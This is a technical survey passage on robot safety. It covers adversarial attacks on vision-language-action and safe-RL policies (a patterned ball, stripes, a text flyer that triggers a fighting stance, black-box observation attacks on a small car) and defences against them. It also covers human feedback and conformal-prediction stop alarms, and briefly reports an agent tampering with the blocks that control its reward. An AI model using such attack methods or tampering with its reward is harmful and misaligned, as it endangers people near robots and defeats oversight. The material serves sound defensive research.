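### Objects and text in view of a VLA model

An attack on a robot that works from camera images may need only an object in view, whereas falsifying a walking robot's tilt reading requires access to the robot itself. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to design a coloured texture for a ball with a radius of three centimetres. They put the ball in the workspace of a two-armed robot without changing the model, the instruction or the robot. The search had black-box access to two VLA models, π₀ and RDT.

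The researchers summarise the effect as a drop in average success of 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points. The table shows that the relative losses are larger. Its averages for the simulated tasks come from the paper's results for 13 separate tasks and differ by up to 2.4 points from the paper's printed averages.

| Setting | Model | Success without the ball (%) | Success with the ball (%) | Drop (points) | Relative loss |
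|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, clear table | RDT | 59.5 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 54% |
| Simulation, clear table | π₀ | 76.7 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 52% |
| Simulation, clutter and varied lighting | RDT | 33.2 | 2.0 | 31.2 | 94% |
| Simulation, clutter and varied lighting | π₀ | 35.7 | 1.8 | 33.8 | 95% |
| Physical robot, five tasks | RDT | 43.2 | 17.6 | 25.6 | 59% |
| Physical robot, five tasks | π₀ | 60.2 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 53% |

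The ball lowered the success rate by about as many percentage points in cluttered scenes as in clear ones. The relative drop was far larger in cluttered scenes, because the models already failed two-thirds of those runs without the ball, and adding it eliminated nearly all the remaining successes. On the physical robot, the ball had about four-fifths of the effect it had in simulation on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues do not give the number of physical runs.

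Yang and colleagues also report no comparison with a plain ball. Extra objects alone can lower a VLA model's success, as the *LIBERO-Plus* tests showed, so part of the drop may not come from the texture. The full search pursued several aims at once, such as making the task fail and pulling the arm off its path. In another experiment, they searched only for a texture that made the arm's motion jerky, and the ball lowered RDT's success on a clear table by 8.2 points and π₀'s by 11.6. A plain ball would probably do no more harm than that, so most of the 32-point and 40-point drops seem to come from the texture.

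The ball reduced success less when fewer cameras could see it, and by 14 to 19 points when only one could. The attack worked better through the wrist cameras than through the overhead one. As noted earlier, a wrist camera helps a policy cope with a moved main camera, but a policy that depends on its wrist camera is also more exposed to whatever comes close to the gripper.

The researchers tested the ball only on the two models and the tasks for which they had designed it, so its effect on other models is unknown. They measured task failures and arm displacement, but did not record whether any run became dangerous. An arm that misses a bottle is a nuisance in a warehouse, but a similar error could be much more serious in an operating theatre.

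Black and white stripes can make a robot or driverless car misjudge its distance from an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The weakness is in the methods that estimate distance from camera images, so a policy that responds correctly to the estimate it receives could still brake unnecessarily or hit an obstacle.

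A robot can treat printed words in its view as an instruction. *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, an article on the Taiwanese news site iThome, describes a 2026 demonstration by VicOne, a company that sells robot security. VicOne had trained a robot dog with a VLA model to make a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting stance when it saw a boxer. On stage, researchers held a flyer with bold text about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog raised its fists. The demonstration shows that text in view can make a robot select the wrong behaviour from those it already has, but gives no success rate.

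RoboSpoof, a later test of robots with altered camera images, had a similar outcome. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, reports that even the most cautious of the five systems could not fully withstand the altered images.

### Policies trained to respect a safety limit

The policies attacked so far were all trained for performance. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second score, called the cost, that counts violations of a safety rule such as a speed limit. Training maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit *d*. The resulting policy can obey the rule almost perfectly, but only when its observations are accurate.

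Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested how little an attacker needs to know to break a safe reinforcement learning policy. Their attacker never sees inside the policy or runs it to try out an attack. Instead, the attacker uses 20 recordings of safe behaviour and a simulator for the same task to build a stand-in for the policy and estimate its safety rule, then plans the attack entirely on the stand-in. During the attack, the attacker reads the robot's observations and alters them within a limit.

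In five simulated driving and flying tasks, the undisturbed policies broke their safety rule in at most about one step per run. The strongest attacks raised average violations to between 12 and 257 steps per run. Most of the runs lasted 300 steps, so the worst-affected policies broke the rule most of the time. Someone monitoring only the reward would have missed the attack in one driving task, where the car's reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 while its speeding steps rose from 0.01 to 11.9 per run.

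Recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the policy under attack, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the resulting costs. A company may therefore gain little by keeping its own data secret if another team has published data for the same task.

The attack did more damage than random noise of the same size in 12 of 15 simulated conditions. In the other three, noise did at least as much damage. The worst-case attack is always at least as damaging as random noise of the same size, so the attacker's search failed to find it in those conditions.

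The researchers tested the attack on a small physical car, which drove around an indoor track using a policy that converts 130 numbers, mostly a compressed camera image, into throttle and steering. The car stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five runs with random noise. An attacker without access to the network's internals drove it off in 17 of 19 runs, typically after 93 of the planned 300 steps. An attacker with white-box access drove it off in all five runs. Keeping the network secret therefore offered little protection against this method, although it did weaken a simpler attack that tries only to change the car's actions as much as possible.

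The attacker altered the 130 numbers inside the robot's software rather than trying to fool the camera from outside. An intruder with that much access might also be able to command the motors directly, so the result is most relevant to robots whose camera data pass through a separate computer or network that is easier to break into than the motor controls.

### What each defence assumes

Adversarial training repeats the attack during training. It looks for a policy π that solves

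minimise over π the [maximum over allowed δ of the expected harm],

so each improvement in the policy prompts a new search for an attack. The repair of ANYmal is a shorter version, with attacks added to a finished policy. This approach assumes that the training attacks resemble those that will come later.

Regularisation makes the policy less sensitive. Training adds the penalty

κ × [maximum over allowed δ of the difference between π(*o*) and π(*o* + δ)],

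where κ sets the strength of the penalty. If no small change in the observation can change the action much, the attacker has little to work with, whatever their goal. This assumes that attacks are small changes to the readings. It offers no protection against a push, and it can make a policy slow to respond when a small change in the readings is real and important.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues ran their attack on six defended versions of the simulated policies. The table gives the average number of steps per run that broke the safety rule, out of at most 300.

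| Training | Circling car | Circling drone | Drone in a corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial, against attacks that raise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial, against attacks that raise cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularisation, version 1 | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularisation, version 2 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
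| Regularisation, version 3 | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded: the policy barely did its task |

Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection. On the circling car, it cut the harm from random noise from 48 unsafe steps to between 0.1 and 15, but left about two-thirds of the harm from the attack. That fits the assumption, because these policies had trained against different attacks. For the drone in the corridor, all three forms of noisy or adversarial training appear to have reduced safety. However, this is one of the conditions in which the attack on the undefended policy did less damage than random noise, so that policy's figure of 65.6 under attack understates its vulnerability. The results also come from only one trained policy per defence and task, so luck may have affected them.

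Regularisation reduced the harm in every test, but it also lowered ordinary reward, which fell from 1,137 to 553 for the drone in the corridor. In another task, cars trained by a method that made them drive more slowly lost a smaller share of their reward, 7% to 15%. They never broke the rule under small and medium attacks, though they did under the largest. Driving more slowly gave them a safety margin that an attack had to overcome before it caused harm.

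The owner of the recordings can also add errors to them before publication to try to spoil the attacker's stand-in. The errors reduced the harm in 14 of 15 tests with the circling drone, but increased it up to 25-fold in some tests with the corridor drone. Where the errors helped, they also made policies that honest users trained on the recordings perform far worse.

Other defences work outside the policy. Huang proposes having a separate model review the task, each action and each irreversible step together with what the cameras show. These checks reduced harm for all six models in the RoboRisk tests and largely preserved their ability to do ordinary tasks. However, they depend on the reviewing model seeing the scene correctly, and an attacker may be able to prevent that with a deceptive object. Popular AI recommends simpler controls, such as limits on motion and emergency stops that no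 model can override. These work even if every model is wrong, but someone has to specify in advance what the machine must never do, which is often impossible.

### How close this is to attacks in the field

Researchers or security companies carried out all of these attacks in simulators, in laboratories and on a stage, and none was a criminal attack on a robot at work. The experiments with the most dangerous results also gave the attacker the most access. To topple ANYmal, an attacker would have to control its commands and falsify its balance estimate at the same time, and the attack on the small car had to run inside its software. Attacks with a ball or a flyer need no access to the robot, but in the experiments they mainly caused failed tasks and wrong gestures.

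The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. If a patterned object reduced an arm's success rate from 60% to 28%, its owner would probably conclude that the arm was unreliable and call the manufacturer. A person watching can press stop without knowing whether the cause is an attack or a smudged lens, but only if there is time, and the adversary toppled the simple walking policy in 1.4 seconds.

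## What people can tell a robot, and how little they need to say

Human feedback can help robots cope with both unfamiliar surroundings and deliberate attacks. Because people's time is valuable, researchers try to make do with sparse feedback, meaning a small amount of human input relative to the robot's experience.

Feedback can be sparse because a person reviews few rollouts. In one experiment by Feldman and colleagues, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52 of them. Feedback can also be sparse because the person says little about each rollout. A verdict of safe or unsafe carries at most one bit of information, and picking out the moment of danger in a 300-step flight adds about eight more (log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2). If all 100 flights had lasted 300 steps, the 100 verdicts and 52 stopping points would have carried at most about 530 bits, or 66 typed characters at eight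 bits each. Finally, a person may interrupt a working robot only rarely, perhaps once an hour. Feedback that is sparse in one of these ways may not be sparse in the others. For example, a pilot who takes over once a day but then flies for ten minutes supplies thousands of commands.

Sparse human feedback is different from sparse reward in reinforcement learning. A reward given only for reaching the goal is sparse, but a program can compute it for millions of runs without any human effort. A person who scores every step of a few short clips gives feedback that is dense within each clip but sparse overall.

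### Five ways to object to a flight

Suppose a drone crossing a room drifts towards a ladder and will fly through it in two seconds. Feldman and colleagues' labeller stopped some flights for going through a ladder instead of around it, and others for passing too close above a table or trying to go underneath. A person could object in any of these ways:

| Form of feedback | What the person sees | What the person does | Skill needed |
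|---|---|---|---|
| Stop label | One flight, live or replayed | Presses stop when the drone seems bound for the ladder | Recognising danger |
| Comparison | Two recorded flights | Picks the one that stays further from the ladder | Telling better from worse |
| Scores over time | One recorded flight | Draws a curve that drops as the drone nears the ladder | Using a scale consistently |
| Takeover | A live flight | Takes the controls and steers around the ladder | Flying a drone at short notice |
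| Spoken correction | One flight, live or replayed | Says "stay a metre away from the ladder" | Putting the problem into words |

A stop label records the drone's state when the person pressed the button, but not why they pressed it. They may have disliked the drone's speed, its heading or its distance from the ladder, and separating these reasons takes labels from many different flights. The label also leaves out how bad the outcome would have been and which way the drone should have turned. But anyone who can recognise a bad flight can give a stop label. People can also choose how cautious to be, by pressing early or by going back through a recording and marking a state several steps before the collision.

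A coarser label covers a whole stretch of a run. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, have the evaluator call a segment unsafe if anything in it was unsafe. Every state in the segment then inherits that label, and the estimated probability that a state is safe is

*g* / (*g* + *b*),

where *g* and *b* are how often the state occurs in segments labelled safe and unsafe. If the drone's launch point occurs 60 times in safe segments and 40 times in unsafe ones, its estimate is 0.6. A point one metre in front of the ladder might occur 5 times in safe segments and 20 times in unsafe ones, which gives 0.2. The method treats anything below 0.5 as unsafe, even though a drone at that point could still turn away. With accurate labels and enough data, the mistakes are all on the side of caution, because a truly unsafe state never occurs in a safe segment.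 Shorter segments reduce these mistakes but require more answers.

Comparing two rollouts is easy, but the answer gives at most one bit of information and cannot show that both were unacceptable. This can put false labels into the data. In *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), which studied several forms of feedback, people chose the safer of two actions. If both were equally safe or unsafe, they could choose either, and the system recorded the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, so one of the two labels was wrong.

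Scores over time carry far more information. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) asked contractors to draw a curve between −1 and 1 with a mouse while looking through a clip. The clips covered 50 steps, less than a second of action, and each took roughly a minute to score. A curve can show that the drone's flight was good at first and got steadily worse, but not what the drone should have done. People also use scales differently. Chirra and colleagues prefer yes-or-no answers partly because earlier research found people less consistent when they give numbers.

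In a takeover, the person demonstrates a solution with a full command at every step, but learning from it still involves guesswork. The adaptive querying study assumes that when a person corrects an action, every other action in that state was unacceptable. If the pilot passed a ladder on the left, a robot using this rule would learn that passing on the right is unsafe. It is also ambiguous when the person doesn't take over, since they may have approved or may have been looking elsewhere.

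Words can express a general rule, such as "never fly through or under furniture", that would take many labels to convey. They convey exact distances and timing poorly, and the robot has to connect the words to what its camera shows. Current policies may be unable to do this, since some VLA models did not respond to a changed instruction, and spelling out the hazard did not help in Luo and colleagues' tests.

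### Who decides when the person steps in

In a human-gated system, the person watches the robot and decides when to take over. In a robot-gated system, the robot asks for help, and the person can do something else in the meantime. The formal definitions in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) show why the robot's decision is harder. The person decides using the state *s*, the robot's action *a*ᵣ and the action *a*ₕ they would have chosen. The robot must decide from *s* and *a*ᵣ alone, because it learns *a*ₕ only after the person takes over.

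*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two substitutes for the missing information. The first is novelty. The method trains several versions of the policy on different samples of the data, and the robot asks for help when their actions disagree strongly. The second is risk, defined as 1 minus the estimated chance of reaching the goal. This measures the risk of failing the task, so if flying through the ladder usually gets the drone to its goal, the estimated risk can stay low.

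Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = *C* × (*L* + *I*),

where *C* is the number of takeovers per run, *L* is the time lost in switching control back and forth, and *I* is the average length of a takeover, both in steps. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, their method needed 0.88 takeovers and 43.6 human actions per successful training run. An older method, SafeDAgger, needed 3.89 takeovers but only 19.8 human actions. The burdens are therefore 0.88*L* + 43.6 and 3.89*L* + 19.8, which are equal when *L* is about 8. If switching costs more than eight steps, a few long takeovers are less of a burden than many short ones. *LazyDAgger* (2021), which proposed switching as a measure of burden, reports up to 79% fewer switches than SafeDAgger.

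The supervisor limits how often the robot can ask for help, for example to 1% of steps. The system then sets thresholds for novelty and risk, each at a level that only 1% of past steps exceeded. In the ring task, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, so the total was nearly twice the limit. For a robot that receives fifteen commands a second, even 1% would mean nine requests a minute.

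A budget limits the number of requests, regardless of how many dangerous moments occur. If the robot gets into trouble ten times in a shift and can ask for help six times, it will get through at least four of those times without asking, however good its estimates are. If it gets into trouble only once, at least five of the six requests are unnecessary. Human-gated supervision avoids this limit, but the person has to watch all the time and misses whatever happens while they look away.

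Hoque and colleagues tested this trade-off with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. With the human-gated method, they watched all three robots instead.

| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Tasks completed by the three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 5.1 |
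| SafeDAgger | Robot | 22.1 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 7.9 | 9.2 |

People completed fewer tasks when they gave the robots their full attention than when they answered well-chosen requests between card games. But they did worse when answering SafeDAgger's frequent requests than when simply watching. Each session lasted only 350 steps, so the study does not show how well people stay attentive over a working day. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots also stood idle for an average of 26 steps. An arm can usually wait for help, but a drone heading for a ladder needs something safe to do until help arrives.

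### Choosing questions that teach the most

Many answers give a robot no new information. If a person has already approved fifty flights through the middle of a room, a fifty-first approval adds almost nothing. Chirra and colleagues therefore show the evaluator a run only if it contains enough states unlike those already labelled. The number of questions falls automatically as the policy stops reaching new states. In seven simulated tasks with strict safety limits, their policies had average violation rates of at most 1.9%.

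The adaptive querying study chooses both the situations to ask about and the form of the question. It groups similar states, asks about a few from each group, and then asks more about the groups where the answers were most surprising. The measure of surprise is

sum of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the share of answers in each category (harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful) and *q* is the share that the robot's model predicted. Suppose that the model expected 90% harmless and 10% severe, and the answers were 60% and 40%. The surprise is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would have been zero if the prediction had been right.

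The system chooses the form of each question by weighing how much it has learned from each form, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort an answer takes. It also gives a bonus to forms it has seldom used. It stops asking when the budget runs out or the surprise falls below a threshold. In three simulated tasks where a program supplied the answers, stopping at the threshold worked about as well as using up a fixed budget of 400, and used less.

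Thirty people then trained a physical arm to deliver a soft toy and a rigid box to two bins without hitting the objects in between. They could approve an action, correct it, choose between two actions or demonstrate one by moving the arm. Before training, they tried each form of feedback and rated how much effort it took and how likely they were to respond. Each person used four versions of the system. A mild collision added 5 to the penalty and a severe one added 10.

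| How the system chose its questions | Average penalty | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive situations and forms | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Older method that adapts only the form | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive situations, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Random situations, adaptive forms | 11.55 | 2.26 |

Choosing the situations at random instead of adaptively tripled the penalty. The adaptive system's advantage over the older method is doubtful, because the gap of 1.17 is slightly smaller than the standard error of the adaptive system's average (1.21). There is also no good evidence that adaptive questions reduced effort, since the only statistically significant difference in workload was between random situations and the older method. The system also divides the table into a grid and assumes that people answer immediately and correctly, which makes it hard to apply to a drone in flight.

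### Asking about behaviour that never happened

If people can judge only what a robot has done, the robot has to do something dangerous before anyone can object. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking people about imagined behaviour instead. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a dynamics model, which predicts the result of each action. It uses this model to generate imagined behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The labels train a reward model, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions. The robot acts only after that, using both models to plan.

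ReQueST searches for the imagined rollout τ that maximises

*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ),

where *J* measures how useful the question is, *p* is how probable the dynamics model considers the rollout, and λ sets the weight on realism. If λ is too small, people may be unable to make sense of what they see. If it is too large, they see only ordinary behaviour. The method uses four versions of *J*, which could produce these flights for the drone:

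- Maximum disagreement between several reward models, such as a flight so close to the ladder that the models give different verdicts.
- Maximum predicted reward, such as a short cut through the ladder that the model wrongly considers excellent. The person can correct this before any real drone tries it.
- Minimum predicted reward, such as a direct crash into the ladder, so that the data include clear examples of danger.
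- Maximum novelty, such as a flight under a table that no earlier question included.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in a simple two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, training runs started far from a trap and test runs started near it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state and never entered one, while the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. But the users were simulated, and the dynamics models came from random exploration, which could itself be dangerous on a real robot. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) suggested testing it in three-dimensional worlds next.

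Rahtz and colleagues carried out that test with real people. Their simulated agent collected apples in a three-dimensional arena, and in one version it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that the system could learn its dynamics. Scoring imagined clips took only another 10 hours, and performance stopped improving after about 250 clips. The system needed few judgements, but 94% of the human work went into the exploration required before anyone could make them.

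ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than ordinary reinforcement learning, which had more than 900 even in its best case. All of ReQueST's training falls happened when contractors made mistakes while exploring. When Rahtz and colleagues removed those unsafe runs from the data, the final agent was about as safe as before. But the ReQueST agent was less capable than the ordinary agent, eating two of the three apples on average instead of all three.

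Rahtz and colleagues also replaced the score curves with the simpler labels "good", "neutral" and "unsafe". With these labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten. This is weaker evidence against stop labels than it may seem, because the agent had to learn the whole task from the labels, whereas stop labels for a trained policy only have to indicate what the person considers unsafe.

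Imagined behaviour can mislead a person if the model that generates it is inaccurate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that prediction errors can build up over an imagined run and that planning can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If the model shows the drone flying past the ladder when a real drone would hit it, a person may approve a dangerous flight.

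*StressDream* (2026) counters this optimism by steering a video model towards pessimistic predictions for the same actions. It sometimes predicted failure for recorded runs that had succeeded, but these predictions were not necessarily false alarms, because a risky run can succeed by luck. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also collects feedback on imagined behaviour, but asks people for their reasons as well as their preferences. A reason could show whether a person objected to the drone's speed or to its distance from the ladder.

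### What observers miss

If a person takes one second to notice a problem and press stop, a drone flying at two metres per second travels two more metres. Labelling replayed video removes this time pressure, but a person taking over a live robot still has to react in time. Some dangers also give no warning. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation that can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly. Only a rule about keeping the gripper closed, or practice with plastic cups, would help there.

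Watching carefully is also tiring. Rahtz and colleagues call their contractors' work "extremely monotonous", and a delay in the interface gave some of them mild motion sickness. They recommend frequent breaks and sharing the work among many people. But a larger group will disagree more about what is unsafe.

Feldman and colleagues propose a test for such disagreement. From one person's labels, they build a region that should contain a chosen share, say 90%, of the states where that person would press stop. They then check what share of a second person's stops fall inside it, and repeat the check with the two people swapped. If both shares are near 90%, the labels can go into one set. If the first person stops flights only just before a collision and the second stops them a metre away, many of the second person's stops will fall outside the first person's region. An alarm can then cover both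 regions, which accounts for both people's judgments but causes more false alarms. One of the researchers did all the labelling in their experiments with human labels, so the results do not show how much ordinary users would disagree.

People cannot see some hazards, such as a slippery box or a falsified tilt reading, however carefully they watch. Rahtz and colleagues also worry that future AI systems might tamper with their own rewards in ways people cannot recognise. In a second version of their arena, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning pushed apart two blocks that controlled its reward, then largely ignored the apples. People could label this tampering as unsafe because they could see the blocks and knew what the blocks did.

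### The closest reference to what people want

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour, from human verdicts to signals inside the policy. It concludes that the judgements that are easiest and quickest to obtain are generally the least informative about whether the robot did what people wanted. A human verdict can apply to any task and is the label closest to what people intended, but it takes a lot of effort to collect and can be subjective or inconsistent.

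The case for human judgement is strongest where safety depends on a person's wishes, such as how fast a drone may fly near them. It is weaker for physical limits, because a sensor can measure whether a gripper's force exceeds 200 newtons far better than an observer can, provided that somebody has set that limit and the sensor is working.

Inconsistency also matters more when labels are few. If a labeller presses stop 25 times and one is a mistake, 4% of the examples of danger are wrong, and there may be no similar flight to reveal the error. Asking several people to label the same flights would catch some of these mistakes, but would take time they could spend labelling new flights.

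Wan and colleagues find that researchers commonly use human verdicts to train automatic judges, which need less human effort. They train reward models on comparisons and scores, and use takeovers as new demonstrations. A few dozen stop labels can likewise set the threshold of an alarm that monitors every later flight. How much reliability these automatic judges lose depends on how much new situations differ from the ones people judged.

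## Turning a few stop labels into a calibrated alarm

Feldman and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, published the first version of their alarm in January 2025. The alarm stores the error states from a few dozen stopped runs and sounds when the robot gets too close to any of them. If "too close" means a very small distance, the alarm stays silent in many dangerous runs. If it means a large one, the alarm sounds almost constantly. The group chose the distance with conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps the average miss rate at or below a level ε that the user picks. (In this section ε is always this target, not the error rate or attack limit of earlier sections.)

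### A threshold from ranks

Suppose 25 hikers have walked a trail and a 26th is about to start. If the 26 hikers are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the newcomer's time is equally likely to take any rank from shortest to longest, however hiking times are distributed. The chance that it ranks among the 21 shortest is therefore 21/26, or 80.8%. This is also the chance that the newcomer takes no longer than the 21st-fastest of the first 25.

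In general, the probability that a new score is no larger than the *k*th smallest of *N* past scores is *k*/(*N* + 1), and ties can only raise it. To make it at least 1 − ε, take

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The formula uses *N* + 1 because the new case takes part in the ranking too. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, leaves out this correction and so treats its error level as approximate. With 25 cases and ε = 0.2, leaving it out would mean using the 20th score instead of the 21st, and the probability would fall to 20/26, or 76.9%.

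For the alarm, the past cases are the error states of labelled runs, and the new case is the error state of a future run. They are exchangeable if the policy, starting positions, surroundings and labeller's standards stay the same. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to a two-armed robot, lists reasons why exchangeability fails in practice: successive measurements in a run are correlated, hardware wears, sensors drift, and operators and surroundings change. Feldman and colleagues avoid the correlation by taking only one state from each unsafe run. The other changes can still raise the miss rate, and the increase depends on how far the error states have shifted.

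### The nearest-neighbour alarm

The alarm scores a state *x* by its distance to the nearest stored error state. To set the threshold *r*, Feldman and colleagues compute the distance αᵢ from each of the *N* stored error states to the nearest other one, then take the *k*th smallest of these distances. The alarm sounds whenever the score is *r* or less.

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor, its state is its distance from the entrance, and a person has stopped four flights, at 1, 1.5, 3 and 7 metres. The distances from each stop to the nearest other stop are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 4 metres. With ε = 0.4, *k* is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so *r* is the third smallest of these distances, 1.5 metres. The alarm sounds from the entrance to 4.5 metres and from 5.5 to 8.5 metres.

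With ε = 0.2, *k* rises to 4 and *r* to 4 metres, and the alarm sounds everywhere up to 11 metres. One isolated stop enlarges the zone around all the others. A stricter limit on misses therefore tends to cause more false alarms, especially when there are few stops.

With 25 stops and ε = 0.2, (25 + 1) × 0.8 = 20.8, so *k* is 21 and the threshold is the 21st smallest of the 25 distances. Since *k* cannot exceed *N*, the smallest possible ε is 1/(*N* + 1), or about 3.8% for 25 stops. A 1% miss rate requires at least 99 stops.

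A real drone's state has nine numbers, and a plain distance between two states mixes metres, angles and speeds. The choice of units therefore affects which states count as close. A poor choice leads to more false alarms, but the limit on misses holds for any measure of distance.

### Using every label twice

Conformal prediction usually involves training a classifier on one part of the data and setting the threshold on a held-out part. With only 25 unsafe runs, holding out ten for the threshold would leave just 15 for training and raise the smallest available ε to 1/11, or 9.1%.

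Feldman and colleagues prove that their alarm can use all 25 for both purposes. A new error state *x* brings the total to *N* + 1. Each state's score is its distance to the nearest of the other *N*. This rule treats all the states alike, so if they are exchangeable, their scores are too, and the rank argument applies.

The difficulty is that the old states' scores now depend on *x*, so the threshold would need recalculating for every state the drone reaches. But adding *x* can only bring a state's nearest fellow closer. The new score of an old state *x*ᵢ is

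the smaller of αᵢ and the distance from *x*ᵢ to *x*,

which is never more than αᵢ. The stored threshold is therefore at least as large as the recalculated one, and using it can only add alarms.

In the corridor, suppose that a fifth flight becomes unsafe at 6 metres. The stop at 7 metres is now only 1 metre from its nearest neighbour, so its score falls from 4 to 1. The recalculated scores are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The third smallest gives a new threshold of 1 metre, compared with the stored threshold of 1.5. The new error state is 1 metre from the nearest stop, so either threshold would trigger the alarm.

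The extra caution is small. For an ordinary distance without ties, Feldman and colleagues prove that the alarm region contains, on average, at most (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 1) of future error states. With *N* = 25 stops and *k* = 21, the average is between 80.8% and 84.6%.

### The average alarm and the one that you have

These percentages are averages over all the sets of 25 stops that a labeller might have collected. Anyone who builds an alarm has only one set, which may be unlucky. For a threshold chosen using 25 separate calibration cases, with a target miss rate of 20%, a standard formula gives a 42% chance that a particular alarm misses more than 20% of unsafe cases and a 9% chance that it misses more than 30%.

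The formula does not strictly apply when the same labels are used twice. Feldman and colleagues therefore built the alarm 1,000 times, each time from fresh artificial data with 30 unsafe points. The share of unsafe points covered varied between alarms but generally stayed near the target. It was closer to the target with 60 and 120 unsafe points.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) explains why a guarantee about the average miss rate needs so little data. Suppose a fixed alarm catches all 30 dangerous situations in a test. This doesn't prove that its miss rate is below 5%, because an alarm that misses 5% of such situations would also catch all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). Proving it with 95% confidence would take 59 catches in a row. Conformal prediction needs only 19 dangerous situations to set a threshold with an average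 miss rate of at most 5%.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues had already used this approach to limit missed warnings in driving and robotic grasping. Their method needs a ready-made safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car, whereas Feldman and colleagues learn the score from the stops. Luo, Zhao and colleagues also note that the guarantee suits individual drivers better than companies with large fleets. Most drivers will face at most one collision, so they need only a low chance of a miss on that occasion. A fleet company also has to worry that misses may cluster, which the guarantee does not rule out, although the researchers found little clustering in two driving datasets.

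### What safe flights add

The guarantee limits misses but not false alarms. An alarm that sounded constantly would miss nothing, so the guarantee is of little use unless false alarms are also rare. Some other detectors have the opposite guarantee. For example, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its threshold from successful runs, which limits false alarms but not misses.

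Feldman and colleagues reduce false alarms by also storing states from flights that the person did not stop. The new score is

*s*(*x*) = (distance to the nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to the nearest safe example)²,

and low values trigger the alarm. The threshold comes from the unsafe examples as before, with each αᵢ computed from the new score. The proof still works because the safe examples only change how the method measures the difference between two states.

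Suppose the corridor data also include one safe example, at 5 metres. The four stops now score −15.75, −12, −1.75 and 12. With ε = 0.4, the threshold is the third smallest score, −1.75, so the alarm sounds up to 3.6 metres and from 6.4 metres onwards. The stretch around the safe example where the alarm stays silent has grown from 1 metre to almost 3.

The alarm now also sounds at 20 metres, where nobody has collected any data, because the stop at 7 metres is closer than the safe example at 5. The score depends on which kind of example is closer, not on how familiar the state is. In another unexplored part of the building, the nearest example might be safe, so the alarm would stay silent.

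Subtracting squared distances has a statistical justification. We can estimate how common a state is among unsafe flights by placing a narrow bell curve on each stored example. The logarithm of that estimate depends mainly on the squared distance to the nearest example. The difference between the two squared distances is therefore approximately proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a standard way to decide which of two sources a case came from. The *x*² terms also cancel, so the suspect region has flat sides instead of being made of overlapping balls, and a planner can treat it as a set of obstacles.

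### From one state to a whole flight

A flight contains hundreds of states, but the calculation so far concerns only the error state. That is enough, because an alarm that is silent throughout an unsafe flight is also silent at its error state:

P(silent throughout, given an unsafe flight) ≤ P(silent at the error state, given an unsafe flight) ≤ ε.

If a share β of all flights is unsafe, then at most ε × β of all flights are unsafe and unwarned, again on average over data sets. With ε = 0.2 and β = 0.52, the bound is 10.4%, or 104 of every 1,000 flights. A user who wants no more than 5% of all flights to be unsafe and unwarned can set ε to 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096.

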